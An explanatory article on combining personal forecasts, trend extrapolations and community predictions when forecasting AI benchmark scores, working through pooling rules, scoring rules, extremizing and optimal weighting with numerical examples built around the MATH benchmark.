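# Combining personal forecasts, trend lines and community predictions in forecasting AI capabilities

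## Inside views, trend lines and community forecasts

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence often predict benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and a system's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Forecasters like benchmarks because they can check their predictions on a known date and see how far off they were.

In the summer of 2022, one such question was how high any AI system would score on MATH, a collection of hard high-school mathematics problems, by 30 June 2023. The record at the time was 50.3%.

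Suppose three people answer it. The first reads the paper on the record-holding system and lists what its developers could still improve. They could find a better way to pick among the many answers the system generates, train it on more mathematical text, or give it a calculator. She guesses how many points each change would add and forecasts 72%. The second looks only at past records. The best score was 6.9% in March 2021 and 50.3% in June 2022, a gain of nearly three points a month, and a straight line through those two results reaches the low to mid 80s by June 2023. The third opens the forecasting platform Metaculus and copies its median forecast of 74%.

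All three methods are reasonable, but their answers differ by more than ten points. Several formulas can pool them into one forecast. Using any of them requires specifying what each forecast consists of, because it is rarely just a single number.

### Forecasts as distributions

A range of possible scores, some more likely than others, better describes what the first person believes. She might give 56% as her 10th percentile, 64% as her 25th, 72% as her median, 80% as her 75th and 87% as her 90th. This means she thinks the record has a one-in-ten chance of falling below 56% and is equally likely to fall above or below 72%.

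Density is probability per unit of length. She has put 25% of her probability on the eight points between 64 and 72, which is about 3.1% per point, and only 10% on the thirteen points above 87, which is less than 0.8% per point. Metaculus users draw the density curve directly with sliders, and can build lopsided or two-humped forecasts by adding several curves with different weights. A table underneath shows the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile of the user's forecast and the community's.

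Suppose the record turns out to be 69%. That is five-eighths of the way from her 25th percentile to her median, so if she spread her probability evenly between those two points, 69% is at about the 41st percentile of her forecast. That is a good result, but one question is little evidence. Over many questions, about a tenth of outcomes should fall below a forecaster's 10th percentile and about half below the median. If outcomes keep landing above the 90th percentile, the forecasts are too low.

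Percentages are awkward to average and extrapolate because they stop at 0 and 100. The second person's straight line passes 100% around the end of 2023, which is impossible. The usual remedy is to work in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which has no upper or lower limit.

| Probability or score | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.89 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
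| 90% | 9 to 1 | +2.20 |

Going from 2% to 10% adds eight percentage points and going from 10% to 50% adds forty, but in log odds the two changes are fairly close, at 1.69 and 2.20. This matches how most people think about rare events, since they see going from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10 as a big change of mind. The choice of scale also affects the forecast. A straight line in log odds through the same two MATH results gives 88% for June 2023, several points above the line in plain percentages.

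### Inside view and outside view

The first person's method is what psychologists call the inside view. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. Their best-known example, which the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints at length, comes from Kahneman's own experience.

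In 1976 Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the remaining work would take, and the guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert to think of similar teams at a similar stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years to finish. When asked whether this team was any better, he said it was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later. The team's guesses were the inside view, and the expert's answer was the outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases had gone.

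Trend lines are harder to classify. In a later account in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman explains that the team knew how many chapters it planned and how long the first two had taken, and that "extrapolating was a mistake". So the original example of the inside view was itself a sort of trend line. A review quoted in the mailing-list post *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* likewise counts "extrapolating trends" as inside view. But AI forecasters mostly count a fitted trend as outside view, because it ignores the particular techniques that might raise the score. Both classifications have some merit, since the MATH trend line leaves out causes but relies on the history of a single benchmark. A strict outside view would be based on what happened on other benchmarks in the year after a sudden jump, when progress has often slowed.

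Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"*, which appears on the site of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, criticizes this loose use of the term. Kokotajlo has heard people apply "outside view" to reference classes (the expert's method), trend extrapolation, deferring to a crowd, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. He also lists trend extrapolation as an inside view when the speaker has an argument for why that trend is the right one. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class.

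Kokotajlo worries that other methods benefit from the good reputation that reference classes have earned. He also objects to the common practice of averaging outside-view and inside-view estimates with weights chosen by intuition, which he says the research on forecasting tournaments doesn't recommend. This is a challenge to anyone combining the three answers to the MATH question, since the weights usually come from intuition. He thinks each method has its place, but he wants people to name the one they are using. A listener does learn much more from "I extrapolated the trend" or "I deferred to Metaculus" than from "on the outside view".

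### Where the crowd's number comes from

Metaculus's community prediction for a yes/no question is a median of forecasts, weighted by recency. The platform keeps only each forecaster's latest prediction, numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest, and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest prediction has about 19 times the weight of the fiftieth, and the newest ten have a little over 40% of the total weight. For numeric questions, such as those about benchmark scores, forecasters submit whole probability distributions. Metaculus combines these using the same kind of weights, and people quote the median of the combined distribution.

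The weights depend on the order of forecasts, not their dates, so on a question that gets few forecasts the newest one may be quite old. Metaculus now limits this by withdrawing a prediction after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the forecaster renews it or has changed the setting. On a one-year question, that is about five weeks. Bots' forecasts do not count by default.

Until November 2024, Metaculus had a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, an EA Forum post by a Metaculus employee, describes it as a proprietary algorithm that gave more weight to people with good track records and then pushed the result toward 0 or 1. In the employee's tests, it usually beat the plain community prediction, while using only the best five to thirty forecasters never clearly did. The tests covered only yes/no questions, though, and the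 employee suspected that the results might be very different for numeric questions, which include those about benchmark scores.

Clients pay Hypermind, a forecasting company, for a set of questions, and its forecasters compete for money. Most people on Metaculus take part for rankings, interest and the occasional tournament prize, so "the crowd" can mean quite different groups. On the MATH question in 2022, Hypermind's median forecast was about ten points lower than Metaculus's.

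On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, and readers take a price of 62 cents as a probability of 62%. A trader who believes the chance is 75% expects to gain 13 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Manifold works similarly with play money. For a numeric question, a market can offer contracts for several thresholds, such as "above 70%" and "above 80%", whose prices together describe a probability distribution.

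Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* points out that the site's forecasters buy no shares and stake no money, so Metaculus is not a market, although people often call it one. The post *Metaculus and medians* quotes a complaint that on Metaculus "you can't size your bets", so someone bluffing counts as much as an expert. The post replies that giving each user one vote and taking the median also keeps a few people with extreme forecasts from moving the result much. In a market, a rich person who is wrong can move the price, at least until others find it worthwhile to trade against them.

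### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts are often graded with the Brier score or the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher is better.

Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of open questions in mathematics, that year. AI did solve one, so a 5% forecast gets a Brier score of (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90 and a log score of ln 0.05 = −3.0. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 and −0.69.

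Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a simple rule that fails this test. Suppose the score were just the probability given to the right answer, and the question were whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecaster says 17% and averages 0.72, but one who says 5% averages 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The two proper scores differ most at the extremes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while a forecaster who gave 0% to what happened gets a log score of minus infinity.

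The log score for a distribution uses the probability density at the outcome. If the whole range from 0 to 100 counts as one unit, a flat forecast scores 0, and the first person's forecast, with a density of 3.1% per point at 69, scores about 1.1.

Averages over many questions can hide how small the differences are. On questions that resolved in 2021, the old Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107 and the community prediction had a score of 0.108.

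### Why the three answers overlap

The three answers to the MATH question probably rely on some of the same evidence. The third person's crowd has probably seen the second person's trend line, since forecasters usually look up past scores first. If the first person posted her reasoning online, some of the crowd may have read that too. Metaculus encourages forecasters to explain their reasoning in the comments and learn from one another. Anyone who opened the MATH question page could also read that the 2022 result had landed well outside an earlier crowd's prediction intervals, which gave every reader the same strong hint to go higher.

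Averaging forecasts helps less when their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to miss in the same direction. If three estimates are each typically off by ten points and their errors are unrelated, the average is typically off by about six. If all three make the same mistake, averaging does not reduce the error. AI forecasts may share a mistake in this way, since Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress every year.

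The same problem affects much bigger exercises. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates for human-level AI. They call these methods independent and say that the agreement strengthens the signal, while granting that all of them have serious limitations. "Independent" seems too strong, because the surveyed researchers, the traders and the model-builders had all watched the same AI systems come out. Their agreement is still some evidence, since they could have interpreted those releases differently, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between truly independent methods would be.

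Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts do not anchor the later ones. An individual can take a similar precaution by writing down an independent impression, which is what they would believe from their own reasoning alone, before looking at anyone else's forecast. This keeps the crowd's median from influencing the personal forecast, but it does not remove the influence of a trend line that everybody has already seen.

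## Formulas for pooling several forecasts into one

The simplest way to pool the three answers to the MATH question is to take the median. The person who studied the record-holding system forecast 72%, the Metaculus median was 74%, and the straight trend line gave, say, 84%. The median of these is 74% and the mean is 76.7%. If a trend line in log odds gives 88% instead, the mean rises to 78% but the median stays at 74%.

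This stability is the main reason to use a median, but it also means that good evidence may not change the result. The median would stay at 74% even if the trend forecaster had an excellent reason for going up to 88%. With only two forecasts, the median is the midpoint, so it gives no protection against a wild guess.

Francis Galton argued for the median in 1907, after finding that the middle of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was within nine pounds of the truth. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, finds little agreement on whether the median or the mean is more accurate. When forecasts vary a lot, a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest before averaging, is a reasonable compromise.

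Single numbers leave out how sure the forecasters are, so the other rules pool whole distributions. Suppose Ana and Ben both forecast a benchmark score with a normal distribution (a bell curve), and each forecast gets a weight of one half. Ana's has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 4, so the middle 80% of her distribution runs from about 55 to 65. Ben's has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 8, so his middle 80% runs from about 70 to 90. Their forecasts are far apart, and Ana is much more confident.

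### The linear pool

The linear pool is the weighted average of the densities:

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x), with w₁ + w₂ = 1.

Averaging works the same way for probabilities. Ana sees almost no chance of a score above 75 and Ben gives it a 73% chance, so the pooled probability is 37%.

The pooled mean is 70. The variance (the standard deviation squared) has two parts. One is the average of the two forecasts' variances, (16 + 64)/2 = 40. The other comes from the disagreement between Ana and Ben. Each mean is 10 points from 70, which adds 10² = 100. The total is 140, mostly from the disagreement, so the standard deviation is 11.8. The pooled curve has two humps. Its density is 5.1% per point at 60 and 2.5% at 80, but only 1.4% at 70, so the pooled mean is an unlikely score.

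This is the right answer for someone who thinks that either Ana or Ben has the correct model but cannot tell which. Conveniently, the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the forecasters gave that event, not on how they divided up the rest. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) cites a proof that no other rule both has this property and leaves a unanimous forecast unchanged. Metaculus's combined distribution for a numeric question is a linear pool, so it is usually wider than a typical member's distribution.

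The linear pool does badly when forecasters know what will *not* happen. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, finds nothing, and splits nearly all her probability between the other two. Another expert does the same after looking under the second bed. Together they know that the monster is under the third, but the linear pool gives that bed only 50%. The logarithmic pool, described below, gives it 95%.

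### Quantile averaging

Quantile averaging works percentile by percentile. Ana's 10th percentile is 54.9 and Ben's is 69.7, so the pooled 10th percentile is 62.3. In general, if Q(p) is the score at percentile p,

Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p).

For two normal distributions, the result is a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of the original two, here 70 and 6. It has a single peak at 70, near the low point of the linear pool.

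Someone who uses this rule treats Ana and Ben as two people trying to describe the same bell curve, each placing it somewhat too far left or right and drawing it somewhat too wide or narrow. Averaging then cancels part of those errors. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that averaging quantiles always gives the same mean as averaging probabilities and a lower variance.

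The weakness of quantile averaging is that disagreement about the mean adds nothing to the spread. If Ben were as confident as Ana, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 4, the pooled forecast would have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 4. Its middle 80% would run from 65 to 75, which leaves out both of their medians. When two confident people disagree by twenty points, an onlooker should be less sure than either of them.

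The result also depends on the scale, unlike that of the linear pool. Medians of 90% and 98% average to 94% in percentage points and to 95.5% in log odds. For nearly solved benchmarks, log odds usually work better because they keep the pooled percentiles below 100%.

### The logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities, after raising each to the power of its weight:

f(x) = c · f₁(x)^w₁ · f₂(x)^w₂,

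where c is whatever constant makes the total probability 1. With equal weights, this is the geometric mean of the densities. A score gets a high density only if both forecasters find it fairly plausible.

When the forecasts are normal distributions, the pooled mean is an average in which each forecaster's mean counts in proportion to their weight divided by their variance. Ana's forecast has a mean of 60 and a variance of 16, and Ben's has a mean of 80 and a variance of 64. With equal weights, Ana's mean counts four times as much as Ben's, so the pooled mean is (4 × 60 + 80)/5 = 64. This is one of Ana's standard deviations above her mean and two of Ben's below his. The pooled standard deviation is 5.1.

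This suits someone who takes confidence as a sign of knowledge and thinks the forecasters' evidence mostly overlaps. It works badly if Ana is overconfident. If she had given an honest standard deviation of 8, the pool would have had a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 8. Her overconfidence would therefore have moved the forecast six points and made it much narrower.

Someone who believes that Ana and Ben have entirely separate evidence should go further and multiply the two densities without taking any root. This gives the same mean of 64, but the standard deviation falls to 3.6, because two separate pieces of evidence are worth more than one. (The calculation assumes that all scores looked about equally likely beforehand.)

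| Rule | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle 80% | Chance of a score above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 70 | 11.8 | 57 to 87 | 37% |
| Quantile averaging | 70 | 6.0 | 62 to 78 | 20% |
| Logarithmic pool | 64 | 5.1 | 58 to 70 | 1.5% |
| Multiplying as independent evidence | 64 | 3.6 | 59 to 69 | 0.1% |

Depending on the formula, the same two forecasts can therefore give a chance of more than one in three or of one in a thousand that the score is above 75. The spreads differ because the linear pool treats disagreement between the forecasts as uncertainty, quantile averaging leaves it out, and the two multiplying rules keep only the scores where the forecasts overlap.

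Multiplying forecasts, the rule in the last row, can make the pooled forecast too confident when the forecasters rely on the same information. Suppose that Ben has no view and copies Ana's forecast. The first three rules return her forecast unchanged, but multiplying cuts the standard deviation from 4 to 2.8. If nine people copy her, it falls to 1.3. Forecasters who have all read the same trend line are close to this situation.

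The logarithmic pool can also give two different answers to the same question. Suppose the question is whether the score will be above 70. Ana gives this a 0.6% chance and Ben gives it 89%. Pooling those two probabilities gives 19%, while pooling the full distributions and then calculating the chance of a score above 70 gives 12%. The linear pool gives 45% either way. Anyone using the logarithmic pool for a set of thresholds should therefore pool the full distributions first.

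### Yes/no questions

For a yes/no question, the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of the odds, or the average of the log odds. Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 40%. Their odds are 1/9 and 2/3. The product is 0.074 and its square root is 0.272, which corresponds to a probability of 21.4%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 25%.

The gap between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds widens near 0 and 1. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops from 1% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean falls to about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.3%. Whether the larger drop is good depends on whether the forecaster had a reason for saying 0.01%. If one forecaster says exactly 0%, the geometric mean of odds is also 0%, even if all the other forecasts are high.

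Alex Mennen's post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean when one expert forecasts 1% and another 10%. If you would trust either expert alone but don't know which to believe, you give each forecast a weight of one half, which yields 5.5%. This seems right when exactly one of the forecasts is correct. It is less convincing when both experts have considered all the evidence, because then each forecast is informative but neither has to be exactly right.

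Depending on the stakes, the choice of formula can change which option looks better. Suppose a project pays 500 if it succeeds, and a safe alternative pays 10. One expert gives the project a 10% chance of success and another gives it 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which makes the project worth about 25 on average, more than the alternative. If the forecasts are pooled with the geometric mean of odds, the chance is about 1% and the project is worth only about 5.

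One argument for averaging log odds is that it fits the way evidence accumulates. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, a piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log odds. If a new result doubles every forecaster's odds, pooling the forecasts first and then doubling the pooled odds gives the same answer as pooling the updated forecasts. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities lacks this property. A critic can reply that the new result should also change how much you trust each forecaster, since some expected it more than others, and that fixed weights ignore this.

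*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) matches each proper scoring rule, under a technical condition, with the pooling rule that guarantees the largest gain over picking one of the forecasters at random. For the Brier score, this is the arithmetic mean. If two forecasters give 10% and 40%, picking one at random gives an average Brier score of 0.585 if the event happens and 0.085 if it doesn't. Their mean, 25%, scores 0.5625 and 0.0625, which is better by 0.0225 in both cases. For the log score, the matching rule is the geometric mean of odds, which gives a forecast of 21.4% and improves on the random pick's average log score by 0.067 in both cases. The rule with the best guarantee may not score best in practice.

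No formula can be right every time, because the forecasts alone do not reveal what the forecasters know. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl are each dealt one card from a shuffled jack, queen and king, and the king wins. Ana looks at her card and says privately that Carl has a 50% chance of winning, which she would only say if she did not have the king. Ben looks at his card and also says 50%. Carl must therefore have the king, so the correct pooled forecast is 100%, but any average of the two forecasts is 50%.

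### Extremizing

The card game is an extreme case of a common problem. When people have different pieces of information that point the same way, the group knows more than any member, so the average of their forecasts is not extreme enough. Extremizing is meant to correct this by multiplying the pooled log odds by a factor d greater than 1. For forecasts of 10% and 40%, the average log odds are −1.30. Multiplying by 1.5 gives −1.95, or 12.4%.

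*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* uses a coin to explain the issue. The coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each gives a 2/3 chance that the next flip will be heads. If they saw the same flip, the right pooled forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 3/4, which means multiplying the log odds of 2/3 by about 1.6. The correct factor is therefore 1 or about 1.6, depending on whether the experts saw the same flip, which can't be determined from their forecasts alone.

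Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give a further argument in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Probabilities cannot go above 1, so random errors near the top tend to pull the average down. Suppose the right answer is 95% and two people miss it by 1.5 in log odds, one in each direction. They say 81% and 99%, which average 90%. This problem does not affect the median and arguably does not affect the average of log odds, so it is a reason to correct the arithmetic mean in particular. Their other reason, as in the coin example, is that each forecaster knows others may have information she lacks, so she stays closer to 50% than the whole group should.

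Satopää and colleagues (2014) tested extremizing on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters. Extremizing gave the best Brier scores of the methods they tried, and a factor of about 2 worked well. But they chose the factor after seeing the outcomes, and they considered factors from about 1.2 to 3.9 plausible. In our example, a factor of 1.2 gives 17% and a factor of 3.9 gives 0.6%.

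Neyman and Roughgarden derive an extremizing factor from theory instead. They assume that each additional forecaster adds less the more you already have, and find the factor that does best in the worst case. It is 1.29 for two forecasters and rises toward 1.73 for a large crowd. With two forecasters, plain averaging is guaranteed to get at least 71% of the possible improvement over the prior (what people would have guessed before seeing any evidence). Extremizing raises the guarantee modestly, to 76% with two forecasters and from 25% to 31% with seven. The proofs cover averages of numbers scored by squared error, so applying the factor to log odds is a plausible guess that they don't prove.

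The method moves the average away from the prior, which may be far from 50%. For Ana and Ben, if everyone would have guessed 55 beforehand, the average of 70 moves up to 70 + 0.29 × (70 − 55) = 74.4. For yes/no questions, the choice of prior can reverse the direction of the correction. If the usual rate for such events is 10%, then in the earlier example of 10% and 40%, the first forecaster has learned nothing and the second has found evidence in favour. Applying a factor of 1.5 away from 10% gives 30%, which is higher than either average, while the same factor away from 50% gave 12.4%.

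The main risk of extremizing is that the forecasters share information, as Metaculus users often do. Extremizing then counts the same evidence repeatedly, as multiplying the copied forecasts did. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when it is better to make an average less extreme instead. That is probably better when the forecasters are overconfident and have all read the same article.

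Extremizing can also correct plain underconfidence. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built from several AI agents and reports that language models hedge, for example by saying 60% when 85% would be right. A correction of this kind improved their forecasts considerably. It can help even when the agents all have the same information, but recognizing that they hedge requires a record of their past forecasts.

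### Which rule has done best

The average Brier scores below are for 899 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, and lower is better. Always forecasting 36%, the share of these questions that resolved yes, would have scored 0.230.

| Rule | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
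| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by about 1.5 | 0.126 | 0.111 |

The geometric mean of odds scored better than the arithmetic mean and the median, including on the log score, so matching the pooling rule to the scoring rule did not help here. But giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores more than switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds. In a similar comparison, the three unextremized rules scored almost the same on the most recent 330 questions, at 0.094, 0.091 and 0.090.

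The last row of the table is somewhat suspect because its factor of 1.5 was the best one in hindsight. A factor of 2.5 left the Brier score about the same and made the log score worse, at −0.386 instead of −0.370. Metaculus forecasters were also clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards. Extremizing helps any underconfident group, but the benefit disappears once the group corrects its underconfidence. The theoretical factor is better evidence for a mild correction, because it did about as well as the fitted one without being fitted to these questions.

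For full distributions, the evidence on quantile averaging conflicts. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler found that it performed best on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) used 49 studies in which experts gave percentiles for uncertain quantities. Quantile averaging gave the most informative forecasts, but a statistical test rejected their accuracy at the 5% level in 28 of the 49 studies. Accurate forecasts would normally be rejected in about two or three.

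Both results make sense if the right rule depends on how overconfident individual forecasters are. The linear pool's extra width compensates for individual ranges that are too narrow, but it makes the combined range too wide when the individual ranges are about right. Forecasts of AI benchmarks look more like the first case, since the 2022 MATH result landed well outside an earlier crowd's intervals. The linear pool therefore seems the safer default for them, although Cooke's experts were not forecasting AI.

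### Why equal weights are hard to beat

All these rules need weights. Wang and colleagues report that equal weights often beat weights fitted to past performance, even though it seems obvious that better forecasters should get more weight. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. In the M4 competition, which tested forecasting methods on 100,000 data series, a simple equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series.

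The usual explanation is that the possible gain is small and people estimate the weights badly. Suppose Ana typically misses by 8 points and Ben by 10, and their errors are unrelated. An equal average typically misses by 6.4 points. The best weights are 61% for Ana and 39% for Ben, and they reduce the typical miss only to 6.2. (Correlated errors change the best weights, as the next section explains.)

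Now suppose someone has to estimate these figures from ten past questions. About four times in five, the estimated weight for Ana will be between 40% and 78%. The typical miss is 6.8 points at 40% and 6.6 at 78%, both worse than with equal weights. Few AI forecasters have even ten resolved benchmark forecasts.

Researchers still disagree about the details. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) puts less blame on the weights and more on the forecasts themselves, arguing that errors in building the individual models can easily swamp the effect of different weights. Two sets of weights must therefore be surprisingly far apart before the difference shows. Both explanations imply that choosing between 50–50 and 60–40 isn't worth much time.

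Replacing the average with judgment can also make forecasts less accurate. When Alur and colleagues had a language model read all the agents' forecasts and combine them into one, the result was substantially less accurate than a simple mean because the model gave outliers too much weight. They got better results by having it look for disagreements and search for facts that would settle them.

The success of recency weights on Metaculus is consistent with all this, because those weights follow a fixed formula and nobody has to estimate one for each forecaster. They also have a clear rationale, since an old forecast leaves out recent news. Equal weights make sense only for forecasts good enough to include in the pool. Wang and colleagues note that including poor forecasts makes the combination worse.

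### Adding a chance of no progress

Sometimes the pieces of a forecast answer different parts of the question. Suppose the record on a benchmark is 50%, and Ana thinks there is a 12% chance that nobody beats it by the deadline. If somebody does, she expects a score with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 6. Probability theory leaves no choice about how to combine these. For any score x of 50 or more,

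P(score ≤ x) = 0.12 + 0.88 × P(score ≤ x, given progress).

This is a linear pool, weighted by the probabilities of the two branches. The mean is 0.12 × 50 + 0.88 × 70 = 67.6 and the median is 69.0. The 10th percentile is exactly 50 because the 12% chance of no progress places that much probability at 50. The 90th percentile is 77.2.

The other rules fail here. Quantile averaging with weights of 12% and 88% gives a 10th percentile of 60.8 and a chance of less than 0.1% that the record stays at 50, even though the branch in which it stays there has a weight of 12%. The logarithmic pool gives no answer, because one branch puts all its probability on a single score and the other spreads it over a range.

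The same formula works for any set of mutually exclusive scenarios whose probabilities add up to 1, such as a lab releasing or not releasing its next model before the deadline. Each distribution must be conditional on its scenario. A trend fitted to a history that includes long periods without a new record already allows for some stagnation, so adding the full 12% would count part of the risk twice.

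The same mistake is easy to make when adding a community prediction. That prediction covers all scenarios, so Ana should finish her own mixture before pooling it with the crowd's forecast. Suppose the crowd gives a 10% chance of no progress and Ana gives 12%. Pooling the two equally gives 11%. If she instead pools her progress-only distribution equally with the crowd's forecast, the result has a 5% chance of no progress. Adding her 12% branch afterwards raises this to 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.05, or 16.4%, which is higher than both her estimate and the crowd's.

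## How far to move toward a crowd estimate

A forecaster who already has her own number faces a narrower question than how to pool several strangers' forecasts. Once she sees the crowd's forecast, how far should she move toward it? A simple method is to move every percentile by the same fraction of the gap:

new = (1 − w) · own + w · crowd.

Here w is the weight on the crowd, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (copying it). The forecaster who studied the record-holding system on MATH had a 10th percentile of 56%, a median of 72% and a 90th percentile of 87%. Suppose the crowd's figures are 60%, 74% and 86%. With w = 0.5, hers become 58%, 73% and 86.5%. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt made a similar adjustment in 2022, when he moved his median for MATH from 71% to 73%.

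This is quantile averaging with unequal weights. The choice of w hardly matters when the medians are 72% and 74%. It matters more for the person who extrapolated the trend to 84%, because moving halfway to the crowd's 74% gives 79% and moving four-fifths of the way gives 76%.

### The weight with the smallest squared error

In 1969, J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weight to give each of two forecasts, assuming that neither is consistently too high or too low. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, counts them among the first to build a general model for combining forecasts optimally.

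Let σo be the typical size of the forecaster's own errors, σc the typical size of the crowd's, and ρ the error correlation. If she gives her own forecast a weight of k and the crowd a weight of 1 − k, the expected squared error is

k²σo² + (1 − k)²σc² + 2k(1 − k)ρσoσc.

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best weight on her own forecast:

k = (σc² − ρσoσc) / (σo² + σc² − 2ρσoσc).

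The weight on the crowd is then w = 1 − k. Suppose she typically misses by 8 points and the crowd by 6.

| Error correlation | Weight on own forecast | Weight on the crowd | Typical miss with these weights | Typical miss at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

If her errors are unrelated to the crowd's, her forecast should get more than a third of the weight even though she is less accurate, but it should get none if the correlation between their errors is 0.75.

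If she takes the crowd's forecast and adds some random guesswork of her own, her error is the crowd's error plus noise. When her typical miss is 8 points and the crowd's is 6, the correlation between their errors is 6/8, or 0.75. The correlation is the same if she reasons perfectly but knows only part of what the crowd knows. In both cases, her forecast adds no useful information to the crowd's.

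A crude method that nobody else has tried can improve the crowd's estimate more than careful reasoning that others have already done. Take a forecaster who typically misses by 12 points, twice as much as the crowd, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the crowd's. His forecast should get a weight of 17%, the same as that of the 8-point forecaster with a correlation of 0.6. Including it cuts the typical miss to 5.6 points, compared with 5.9 when the 8-point forecaster's is included instead.

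When the correlation is above 0.75, her weight becomes negative. At a correlation of 0.9 it is −0.53, so if she says 72% and the crowd says 74%, the combined forecast is 75%. This is because she tends to miss in the same direction as the crowd but by more, so if she is below the crowd, the truth is probably above it. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) shows that when the correlation is this high, a slightly different estimate of it can change the weights a lot. Allowing somewhat negative weights improved the paper's results on European economic forecasts, but someone with a short track record should probably use a weight of zero instead.

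Bates and Granger illustrated the value of combining forecasts with two sets of monthly forecasts for 1953, which *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reprints. The mean squared errors were 196 and 188, and averaging the forecasts reduced the error to 150. These figures imply an error correlation of about 0.56, so averaging removed about a fifth of the squared error even though the two methods tended to err in the same direction.

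Few people know how strongly their errors correlate with the crowd's. To estimate this, a forecaster needs past questions on which she recorded both her forecast and the crowd's. With ten such questions and a true correlation of 0.6, her estimate would typically fall between 0.4 and 0.8. The resulting weight on her own forecast could be anywhere from 27% down to zero, but this makes little difference to her accuracy, because her typical miss stays between 5.9 and 6.0 points across that range. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that uncertainty about the weight adds an error equal to the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. Getting the weight right therefore matters most for people who often disagree with the crowd. Developers of AI forecasting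 systems can fit the weight to hundreds of resolved questions, but most individuals have to make a rough guess.

The formula also gives the size of disagreement to expect. With typical misses of 8 and 6 points and a correlation of 0.6, the two forecasts should usually be about 6.5 points apart. If they are 20 points apart, one of the assumed errors is probably too small, or one side knows something important. Looking for the reason is then better than applying the usual w.

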